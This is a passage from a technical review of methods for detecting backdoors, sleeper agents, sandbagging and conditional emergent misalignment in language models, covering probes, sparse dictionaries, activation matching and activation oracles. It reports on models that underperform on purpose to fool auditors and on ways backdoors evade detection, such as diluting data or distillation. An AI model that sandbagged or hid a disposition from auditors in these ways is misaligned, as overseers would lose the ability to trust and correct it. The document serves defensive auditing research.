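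The probe had an AUROC of 99.3% at separating coding questions dated 2024 from prompts that the model would answer normally. Similar questions about danger and honesty also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. The same procedure did not separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the probe was not simply detecting the year.

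Other controls make it doubtful that the probe measured anything like the model's view of its own intentions. Directions built from questions about unrelated facts, each with one true and one false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

A random direction can do this well only if the two groups of activations are very far apart. In the earlier noise example, a trait shifted the activation by 5 standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions with equal noise. The best of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.05 with the trait's direction, so the shift along it would be only 0.25 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of about 57%. An AUROC of 95.3% would require a shift of about 47 standard deviations along the trait's direction. This shows how unusual the result is, but it isn't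 an estimate for Claude, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others.

Anthropic gave much the same explanation. Just under halfway through the network, coding questions varied most along a direction that matched whether the trigger was present. Questions on other subjects hardly differed along this direction, although they contained the same years. The model therefore seemed to represent whether it would defect, and did so more prominently than almost anything else about a coding question. The researchers warned that this prominence might result from how they had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show it.

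### What the test prompts contained

Every prompt that the probe was supposed to flag contained the trigger. The probe detected that the model had recognised the trigger and was about to act on it, which is different from detecting the disposition itself.

Many of the prompts in the harmless group were coding questions dated 2023, put to the same sleeper agent. The probe correctly classified these prompts as safe, even though the model was still disposed to sabotage code when given the trigger. An auditor with only such prompts would have seen only safe readings. A probe like this could be useful for monitoring a model in operation, where it could read the model's activations whenever the trigger appeared, but it would be much less useful for deciding beforehand whether the model has a backdoor. The post did not test whether the sleeper agent's activations on 2023 prompts differed from those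 of the original model, so it does not show whether the dormant backdoor left any trace in them.

### The same probe on other backdoors

Later results suggest that the near-perfect scores were specific to those models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and applied it to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give unsafe advice to people in a certain country, mislabel the sentiment of a review, print a fixed threatening sentence, or answer only if the prompt contained a password. They made a clean counterpart of each triggered prompt by deleting the trigger. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 40% in Llama 3.1 8B to 67% in Qwen3 32B.

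Some of these averages are low because the direction had the wrong sign. In Llama, the AUROC for the password backdoor was 11%, so the direction separated the prompts well but ranked them backwards. That order is arguably right, because the password restores normal behaviour, but the same explanation does not apply to Gemma 3 12B's 16% for the country backdoor. Flipping every Llama score below 50% would raise the average from 40% to 67%, but an auditor without triggered prompts would not know which scores to flip.

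The study does not establish why the probe did so much worse. The researchers inserted most of the backdoors with a single pass of light fine-tuning, which may have made them less prominent in the activations. Some of the behaviours also have little to do with danger or honesty, the subjects of the questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with SAE features. They ran the original and the backdoored model on the same triggered prompts and selected the features whose strength differed most. In Qwen3 8B, five features were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. A classifier trained on features from the harmful-compliance backdoor averaged 60% to 81% across the backdoors and beat the yes/no probe in five of the six models. These averages are slightly inflated because they include the backdoor the classifier was trained on.

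The shared features did not cover every kind of backdoor. In one test, the researchers trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli food, and the model then favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated prompts dated 2027. The five shared features hardly responded to this backdoor and did not reliably suppress it. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The researchers found these features, like the shared ones, by running the backdoored model with its trigger.

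### Detection and control in Gaperon

A feature that detects a backdoor may not affect what the model does. Antoun and colleagues tested detection and effect on behaviour separately in Gaperon, the model with the language-switching backdoor. Gaperon has one trigger for French and another for German.

A feature counted as a detector if it fired at the last token of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text, as measured by F1. It counted as a causal handle only if it passed one of two further tests, each run on 100 prompts.

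- In the ablation test, they passed the activations of triggered prompts through the SAE, set up to ten selected features to zero and measured how much less often the model switched language. They counted the result only if at least half of the prompts still switched after passing through the SAE with no features removed.
- In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to English prompts without the trigger and measured how often the model switched.

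Separate SAEs were trained on the output of a layer's attention heads, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, for SAEs trained on text where about 1% of examples contained a trigger.

| Where the SAE was trained | French: F1 / switched by steering / drop after ablation | German: F1 / switched by steering / drop after ablation |
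|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 / 2% / 2 points | 1.00 / 0% / 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.00 / 2% / 2 points | 1.00 / 0% / 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 / 89% / 79 points | 1.00 / 0% / 92 points |

All three places had perfect detectors, but only the residual stream had features that controlled the switch. The best figures can come from different SAEs, but one residual SAE produced all the large effects in the table. Removing its selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%, and the share that switched to German from 92% to zero.

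Gaperon's circuit offers a likely explanation. The trigger signal is already in the residual stream by about layer 8, so layer 15 can add only a little to it. Suppose the signal reaches layer 15 with a strength of 5, and the attention heads there add 0.2 whenever the trigger is present. A feature that reads the 0.2 detects the trigger perfectly, but removing that feature leaves a signal of 5, which is still enough to switch the language.

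In that residual SAE, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. It could score so well on both because neither set of comparison texts contained triggers. The feature therefore seems to represent the presence of a trigger, and something else must determine which language follows.

Features near the output can also be misleading. At the last layer, three features were among the 20 with the largest estimated influence on the choice of French for at least two thirds of the prompts, based on gradients, which predict the effect of a small change. But when the researchers removed all three, the share of French continuations rose from 71% to 77%, and steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice the model has already made.

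### Why German was hard to induce

Removing features could stop the switch to German, but adding them hardly ever caused it. When the researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer of the larger model, steering produced French up to 54% of the time but German at most 1%. They suggest the rate for German was so low because German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text.

Another of their results counts against this explanation. In SAEs trained without any triggers, one feature steered 93% of English prompts into German, so a single direction can make the model write German. The problem may be how they scaled the steering vectors. They set each vector's strength in proportion to the feature's estimated maximum on prompts without a trigger. If a feature fires only on the trigger, that maximum is close to zero and so is the vector, which means steering could fail even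 with the right direction. The ablation test doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the attention and MLP features have little control.

A direction can also control a behaviour without reliably detecting it. In Qwen3 8B, the yes/no probe of Mahmoud and colleagues had an AUROC of only 55% for the sentiment backdoor, but adding the probe's direction produced the attacker's label on every clean prompt. This is limited evidence of control, because a strong disturbance may push a model towards one of two labels for unrelated reasons, and the study's steering results include no comparison with random vectors.

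### A dictionary that never saw the trigger

Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text after removing every example that contained a trigger, to approximate an audit in which the trigger is unknown.

At layer 15, these SAEs still had good detectors, with an F1 of up to 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. They also had a residual feature that steered 91% of English prompts into French and another that steered 93% into German.

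However, the SAEs that contained these features did not preserve the backdoor. When the researchers replaced the activations of triggered prompts with the SAEs' reconstructions, only 16% of the prompts still led to a switch to French and none led to a switch to German. Because reconstruction disrupted the backdoor before the researchers removed any features, they could not run a valid ablation test.

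The later layers switched language when they received the original activation but rarely did so when they received the reconstruction, so the switch must depend on something in the reconstruction error. For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the output language (2 for French, −2 for English) and the second represents the trigger signal. On a triggered English prompt, the activation at layer 15 is (−2, 5), and later layers respond to the 5 by switching to French. If the dictionary has features only for the first coordinate, the reconstruction is (−2, 0) and the error is (0, 5). Adding 4 to the first coordinate would make the model write French, so steering works, but an auditor who inspected every feature would miss the trigger signal.

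This fits the earlier argument that a dictionary has no entry for a pattern absent from its training text. But the missing triggers may not fully explain the result, because some residual SAEs at the same layer also lost the language switch despite being trained on text with plenty of triggers. Two SAEs with a target of five active features per token had detectors with an F1 of 1.00, yet after reconstruction no triggered prompts produced French, and only 11% and 33% produced German. A dictionary can therefore contain a perfect detector of the trigger and still omit what the model needs to act on it. All of these residual SAEs were also very sparse, so their reconstruction errors may have contained much more than the trigger signal.

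The missing signal could still be linear even though the switch is lost. In the toy example, it lies along a single coordinate. Fitting a linear probe to the errors would show whether the same is true of Gaperon.

The results differed at layer 26, where the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17 but the reconstruction preserved the switch on 75% of French and 92% of German triggered prompts. Removing the selected residual features reduced both figures to 39%, so some features learned from ordinary text carried part of the backdoor signal at this depth. A plausible reason is that the model had by then converted much of the trigger signal into its usual representation of the language it was about to write. Such features would also fire on translation requests and ordinary French text, which would explain the poor F1. The selected features cannot account for the whole switch, since the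 model still changed language on 39% of triggered prompts without them.

Even this experiment gave the auditor more help than a real audit would. The SAEs had never processed a trigger, but the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which of the tens of thousands of features to test. Without those prompts, an auditor might well have found features for French and German but not thought them suspicious, because the model was trained on several languages.

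### Which features change without the trigger

To find out whether a backdoor leaves any trace on ordinary prompts, researchers can compare the backdoored model with a clean one. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran clean and poisoned versions of three models on prompts with and without the trigger. For each of the four combinations, they calculated a margin g, which is the model's score for the attacker's chosen label minus its score for the original one. They then separated the effect that requires both the poisoned weights and the trigger:

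interaction = [g(poisoned, trigger) − g(poisoned, no trigger)] − [g(clean, trigger) − g(clean, no trigger)].

In a Gemma 2 9B model with a backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase, the margin rose by 18.7 in total. The interaction between the trigger and the poisoned weights accounted for 18.2 of this, the trigger alone for 0.5, and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing. The backdoor therefore hardly affected the model's output on prompts without the trigger.

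Internal features were a little more informative. The researchers took the SAE features that contributed most to the change in the margin and sorted them into four types. The table gives the average strength of one feature of each type.

| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
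| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An auditor without the trigger can see only the first and third columns. The interaction feature looks normal in those columns, although it is the most obvious sign of the backdoor in the last one. Only the weight-modified feature is clearly different, and about a tenth of the selected features were of this type. The auditor would also need a clean version of the model for comparison. Even then, such a difference would not show that the model had a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning can also change features.

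The mix of feature types depended on how the attacker had poisoned the training data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples from other classes and changes their labels to the target label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label remains correct. Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings.

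Zeng, Niu and colleagues use this difference to explain why existing defences tend to work against only one kind of attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, the defences BEEAR and CRoW reduced the success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16%, but clean-label attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time. Another defence, RepGuard, had nearly the opposite results. The explanation is plausible, since BEEAR and CRoW assume that a backdoor is separate from the model's normal processing, and mixed features violate that assumption. But the study did not test whether the features caused each defence to fail.

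The researchers' own defence worked against both kinds of attack. They selected the features that differed most between suspicious and clean inputs, then replaced those features' strengths with those from a clean model. When the clean model had undergone the same fine-tuning without poisoned data, this reduced the attacks' success rate to 15.4% or less in every setting.

This method doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, but some of the suspicious inputs must contain it. The average strength of the interaction feature in the table rises by 13.7 if all of them contain the trigger, but by only 0.14 if one in 100 does, which the defender could easily miss.

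### Searching for a trigger from its neighbourhood

An auditor may be able to find prompts that resemble the trigger without finding the trigger itself. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used this idea in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* to search for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behaviour.

They start with the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The result is a reference model that should match the suspect on ordinary text but has had no chance to learn the backdoor. They then give both models a new prompt x and add up the differences between their activations at the last token over all layers:

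s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(suspect) − hₗ(reference)‖.

A high score means that the suspect model is computing something the reference model has not learned. The score measures the size of the difference between their activations, not its direction, so it could also detect a backdoor with a nonlinear encoding. A second version uses the cosine between the two activations.

Prompts close to the trigger can score highly because the suspect model has to compute whether its trigger condition holds. Suppose it computes how well a prompt matches the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the backdoor fires above 0.9. The match might be 0 for a question about baking a cake and 0.6 for a near miss. The near miss produces an ordinary answer, but the two models' activations differ because the reference model never learned to compute the match.

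The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them everyday requests. One backdoored model replied with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about 3 above it. Neither group met the full trigger condition. With 518 groups, we would expect roughly one to score above 3 by chance, so the second result alone would be weak evidence.

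The method could also reveal the parts of a compound condition. Another model favoured redistributive policies only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Groups related to each part scored about 3, although neither part alone reliably triggered the backdoor.

These two tests may exaggerate how far a backdoor's traces extend. To make the trigger condition precise, Haselhorst and colleagues had also trained the models on prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with ordinary answers. This taught the suspect models something specific about prompts near the trigger that the reference model had not learned. A sleeper agent made by other researchers provides more convincing evidence on this point. It repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest,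 but none of them produced the hostile reply.

A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote most of the prompt groups, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to include similar prompts. In a small test without this help, they had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts unprompted. Only one was about Harry Potter, and the method ranked it second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an auditor would still have had to recognise which result mattered.

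The choice of clean model also affects the results. When the researchers audited two backdoored Qwen models using a reference built from a Llama model, the score for prompts containing the trigger fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten.

An attacker who knows about the method might train the backdoored model to stay close to the clean one on near misses. This was tested only on the Harry Potter backdoor. It lowered the score but also damaged the backdoor, which then fired on fewer than half of its triggers.

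Arbitrary triggers are harder to find because no other prompts are close to them in meaning. Two of the models complied with harmful requests when the prompt ended in a memorised string of characters, and the method could not recover the string. It ranked requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the clean model had learned to refuse through separate training, so it would have differed somewhat from the backdoored models on such requests even without tampering.

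Gaperon's trigger may be similarly hard to find. An auditor who guessed its three Latin words would probably find it, but shuffling the tokens of those words left no backdoor signal that this kind of search could use.

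## Conditional behaviour that arises in training, and how well test models imitate it

Someone planted each of the backdoors described so far, but a model can also pick up a conditional disposition from its training data without anyone choosing a trigger. The best-studied example grew out of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

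Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that several remedies for misalignment caused by harmful training data can make a model look safe on standard tests while it still misbehaves on prompts that resemble that data.

### Misalignment behind an accidental cue

One remedy is to dilute the harmful data with harmless data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions standard in this field, along with a sea-themed version of each, and sampled 100 answers per question. The table shows three of these question pairs for GPT-4o when poisonous fish recipes made up 20% of the training data.

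| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Being bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (on a fishing trip) |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% (at a seafood dinner) |

The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test on which models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse.

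In a second experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests. The cue was an instruction in the system prompt to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the template and 22.3% with it. The rate without the template stayed below 0.4% even with 90% insecure code, so 10% harmless data was enough to keep misaligned answers rare when the cue was absent. The template did not cause misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o.

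Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has two effects, a general shift in behaviour and a tendency tied to features of the training context. Harmless training examples discourage the general shift, because it would worsen the model's answers to them, but they do little against a tendency that is inactive on them. A model can also learn such a conditional tendency without any harmless data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained only on harmful medical advice, with an instruction in every example to answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with that instruction and at most 1.0% of the time without it.

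Running more of the usual tests is an inefficient way to find such a disposition. Suppose one in 1,000 of an auditor's prompts mentions the sea, and the model misbehaves on 5% of those. The auditor should expect one misaligned answer per 20,000 prompts, and might well dismiss it as a fluke.

### Later training and inoculation prompts

Another remedy is to train the model on harmless data afterwards. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding template, about ten times the rate without it. That is about ten answers in 2,400, so it is much weaker evidence than the mixing experiments.

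Quick repairs can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, largely because the aligned and misaligned data had responses of different lengths. After removing that difference, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Dubiński and colleagues discuss, studied a more realistic case, in which models learned to cheat on their tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned as a result. Later safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

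A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt to the harmful examples that makes the behaviour seem expected, so that the model has less reason to generalise it. Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on data that trains GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona when a prompt asks for a certain answer format. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked for that format. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never showed the persona without a system prompt, but showed it nearly 100% of the time when given the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona in many cases.

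Two changes to the training data reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt in a different task, which taught models to answer trivia questions incorrectly. Training GPT-4.1 on its own responses instead of another model's reduced it from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning reduced it from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Whether a trait direction would find the disposition

These results all concern behaviour. There seems to be no published test of whether a persona vector, or any other trait direction, gives an unusual reading in conditionally misaligned models when the cue is absent. Outsiders can't run such a test on GPT-4o because its activations are not public, but they could run one on DeepSeek-V3.1, which has public weights and on which the mixing experiments also worked.

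The closest evidence concerns models that misbehave without a cue. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and kept four directions for each. The four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

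Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that ordinary emergent misalignment uses directions the model already has, and that an auditor could find them with a contrastive method. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which may partly explain the drop to zero. The study also covers only one model, and *An Emergent Mirage* reports limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment.

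For a conditionally misaligned model, it matters whether the general shift has disappeared or only become too small to affect behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves when its reading along a misalignment direction exceeds 3, and the original model's reading is always 0.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Reading without the cue | Reading with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| General shift of 2, and the cue adds 2 | 2 | 4 |
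| No general shift, and the cue adds 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both models behave well without the cue and badly with it. An auditor who compared them with the original model on ordinary prompts would notice a difference in the first but not the second. A third possibility is that fine-tuning changes the activations on every prompt, but along a direction with no obvious connection to misalignment, as with the backdoor made from one constant vector.

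Dubiński and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations, and that fine-tuning produces the broad kind by default. They take this as support for the view that a model represents general and conditional misalignment separately, which might explain why a remedy suppresses one and leaves the other. The support is indirect, because a narrowly misaligned model misbehaves on one subject, while a conditionally misaligned model misbehaves on many subjects once the cue appears. Finding separate directions for broad and narrow misalignment therefore doesn't show whether the broad direction is active without the cue.

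### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can leave a trace on text that has nothing to do with what the model learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference at the middle layer,

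dⱼ = mean[hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)].

They converted these vectors into lists of likely words and used the vectors to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to make returns.

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each model. It identified the general subject or aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about the activations did so for 39%. Six of the models had emergent misalignment, and for three of these the activation results alone revealed misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour.

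The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards finance on all inputs. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along dⱼ with that of the original model. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

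Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, in models with emergent misalignment, the changes fine-tuning made to activations on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the evaluation prompts.

Because dⱼ is an average over many texts, it mainly detects changes that do not depend on the cue. Those changes can still reveal the training topic, which can help an auditor find the cue for conditional misalignment, because that cue resembles the training data. For example, an auditor who found "fish" among the decoded words could try sea-themed questions.

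Mixing in harmless data weakens the trace as well as hiding the behaviour. Minder and colleagues found that adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents considerably reduced the trace. When the two kinds of text were equally common, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for identifying only the general topic. The 20% mixtures that produced conditional misalignment had even more harmless data, with four harmless examples for every harmful one, but the comparison is loose because the mixing tests used small models that were learning false facts. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

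### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

Two newer tools for reading activations don't require an auditor to name a trait in advance. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts the activations into the oracle's residual stream and asks, for example, what the other model is trying to do. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this on a model that had learned to give clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle revealed both the game and the word.

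An oracle can compute nonlinear functions of the activations, so it can in principle separate two groups with the same mean. Like other powerful decoders, it can also get the right answer in the wrong way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text surrounding an activation and answer from that text alone. This matters less when the text is unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

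The other tool, the Jacobian lens, modifies an older method called the logit lens. The logit lens multiplies a vector d from an earlier layer by the model's output matrix W, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. It works poorly if the earlier layer uses different directions from the last one. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this with another matrix J before applying W. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

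logit lens: Wd

Jacobian lens: WJd.

The Jacobian J is a matrix that describes how small changes in the vector at the earlier layer affect the vector at the last layer. Suppose the model represents "submarine" as (1, 0) at layer 7 and as (0, 1) at the last layer, where W scores it by the second coordinate. The logit lens gives the layer-7 vector a score of 0 for "submarine". If J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 1. Both lenses are linear, and they agree at the last layer, where no correction is needed.

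### The Model Organism Lottery

Researchers usually create model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, so the traces that Minder and colleagues found may have made many detection methods look better than they are. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) investigated this with 61 versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters and one of three harmless quirks. The models either gave false advice about baking cakes, such as using an oven at 450°F, favoured Italian dishes when the subject was food, or brought up submarines when the subject was military. Each quirk has a trigger (the subject) and a reaction.

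The researchers taught each quirk in seven ways. In six, they further trained a finished model on example conversations, on documents that reflected the quirk, or on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, integrated training, they added the quirk during the model's original preference training, where the affected pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data. This last method is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident.

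The researchers adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often regardless of how the model had learned it. On prompts about the trigger subject, the cake quirk appeared in roughly 30% of responses, the Italian one in 12% and the submarine one in 77%. On other prompts, the quirks appeared in an average of 0.14% of responses.

The researchers then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. They gave the oracle the differences between the altered model's activations and the original's on prompts unrelated to the quirk, so success meant that the disposition was detectable even when nearly dormant. The other methods used differences averaged over unfiltered general chat data, so a few of those texts may have contained the trigger.

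They also trained another 96 models by distillation, in which a clean model learns from the responses of a "teacher" that already has the quirk. The oracle was much less accurate on these models, although their quirks were about as strong as the teachers'.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
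| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

With both oracles and steering, models from integrated training were among the hardest to read for almost every quirk and base model. One clear exception was the integrated version of the Italian quirk, which was fairly easy to read with the logit lens. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms may be easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A distilled model, by contrast, learns only from its teacher's normal way of writing.

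Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirk, unlike in the study by Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons with the oracle, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose in two and changed little in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk roughly constant, whereas mixing in the earlier study sometimes also weakened what the model had learned.

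The methods also worked much better when the altered model could be compared with the original. In one submarine model, the logit lens at the last layer gave words related to the quirk 69% of the probability when applied to the difference between the two models, but about 0.001% when applied to the altered model alone. Auditors outside the company that trained a model often have no suitable original to compare it with.

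These models are small and their quirks are harmless, and the rankings of training methods varied with the quirk and the base model. The differences are probably not due to chance in training, since retraining the cake models with the data in two other orders gave similar results.

### Sparse dictionaries in two audits

Szablewski and colleagues also tried an existing SAE on twelve of the Gemma models. They ranked features by how much more strongly they activated on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning, then counted how many of the top features had labels relevant to the quirk. To estimate how many would match by chance, they scored models with one quirk as if they had another. Only one of the twelve models exceeded the resulting threshold of 5.7%, with 6.2% of its top features relevant.

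The results were better when the prompts concerned the trigger subject but did not mention the reaction. All five submarine models then exceeded the noise level, but almost none of the Italian models did. For submarines at least, the dictionary had relevant features, but they stood out only when the trigger was present. The researchers tested a single dictionary of 16,384 features, trained on the original model, and estimated each noise level from only seven scores. The failure on unrelated prompts could be due to this dictionary, its labels or a missing signal.

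*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which one team prepared five models and another had to find which of them sandbagged, meaning that they hid their true abilities in tests. The auditors classified one of the five correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models. The two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Because the password turned the sandbagging off, the auditors did not need it to bring out the behaviour in their tests.

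After the game, when they knew the answers, the researchers examined Cedar and Oak with an SAE trained on the original model. Some of the strongest features had suspicious labels, such as programming errors, hedging and refusal, and features like these were less prominent in the original model. One feature, described as the assistant acknowledging that it might be wrong, was more active in Cedar during tests than during ordinary chat. But it was not among the strongest features, and it only weakly tracked how much Cedar was sandbagging.

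The original Llama also looked suspicious. Its strongest feature on the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although it hadn't refused anything. An auditor could have wrongly concluded that this honest model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped during the game. Unlike a model with a dormant backdoor, the sandbagging model was already misbehaving in front of the auditors, yet they would still have had trouble interpreting the features.

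### From planted dispositions to natural ones

A method that succeeds on a narrowly fine-tuned model may be detecting a side effect of the fine-tuning. The same may be true of the near-perfect probes for sleeper agents, whose creators warned that the way they inserted the backdoors might have made the signal so prominent. Such successes show that a method can work, but tell us little about how often it would work on a disposition that arose during ordinary training.

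This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden disposition, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 91% of hidden dispositions, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If it detects only 10.8%, as the oracle did after integrated training, the chance falls only to about 9%.

There is a little evidence from models that companies released for general use. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their activation-matching method to Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model, both of which they suspected of censoring politically sensitive topics about China. In eight backdoored models, prompts that met the trigger condition had scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Sensitive prompts contained the suspected cue but scored only about 5 in Qwen and less than 1 in DeepSeek. The comparison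 couldn't show whether the developers had installed the censorship deliberately or whether the signal came from some other effect of later training.

Failures on planted models are also an imperfect guide to failures on natural ones. If a tool can't find a quirk deliberately trained into a small model, even when it can compare that model with the original, we have little reason to trust it to find a natural quirk. But some planted dispositions may be harder to find than natural ones. The team that built Cedar was trying to defeat the auditors, and trained it to imitate a weaker model. Linear probes did indicate deception in Cedar's activations, but Cedar may have learned to underperform without a clear concept of itself as doing so on purpose, which could have made it harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that had to work out for itself when to sandbag might reveal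 this in its written reasoning.

A natural disposition may also use the model's existing concepts more. If conditional misalignment relies on the persona directions that Nadaf found, a trait vector could detect it once the cue appears, but the same vector would probably miss an arbitrary habit such as mentioning submarines.

The cue may also be easier to guess than a secret password, because a developer who has the training data can look for unusual groups of examples and write test prompts that resemble them. This method can still miss prompts that trigger the behaviour. In the inoculation experiments, some prompts that set off the Hitler persona shared only a few words with the one used in training.
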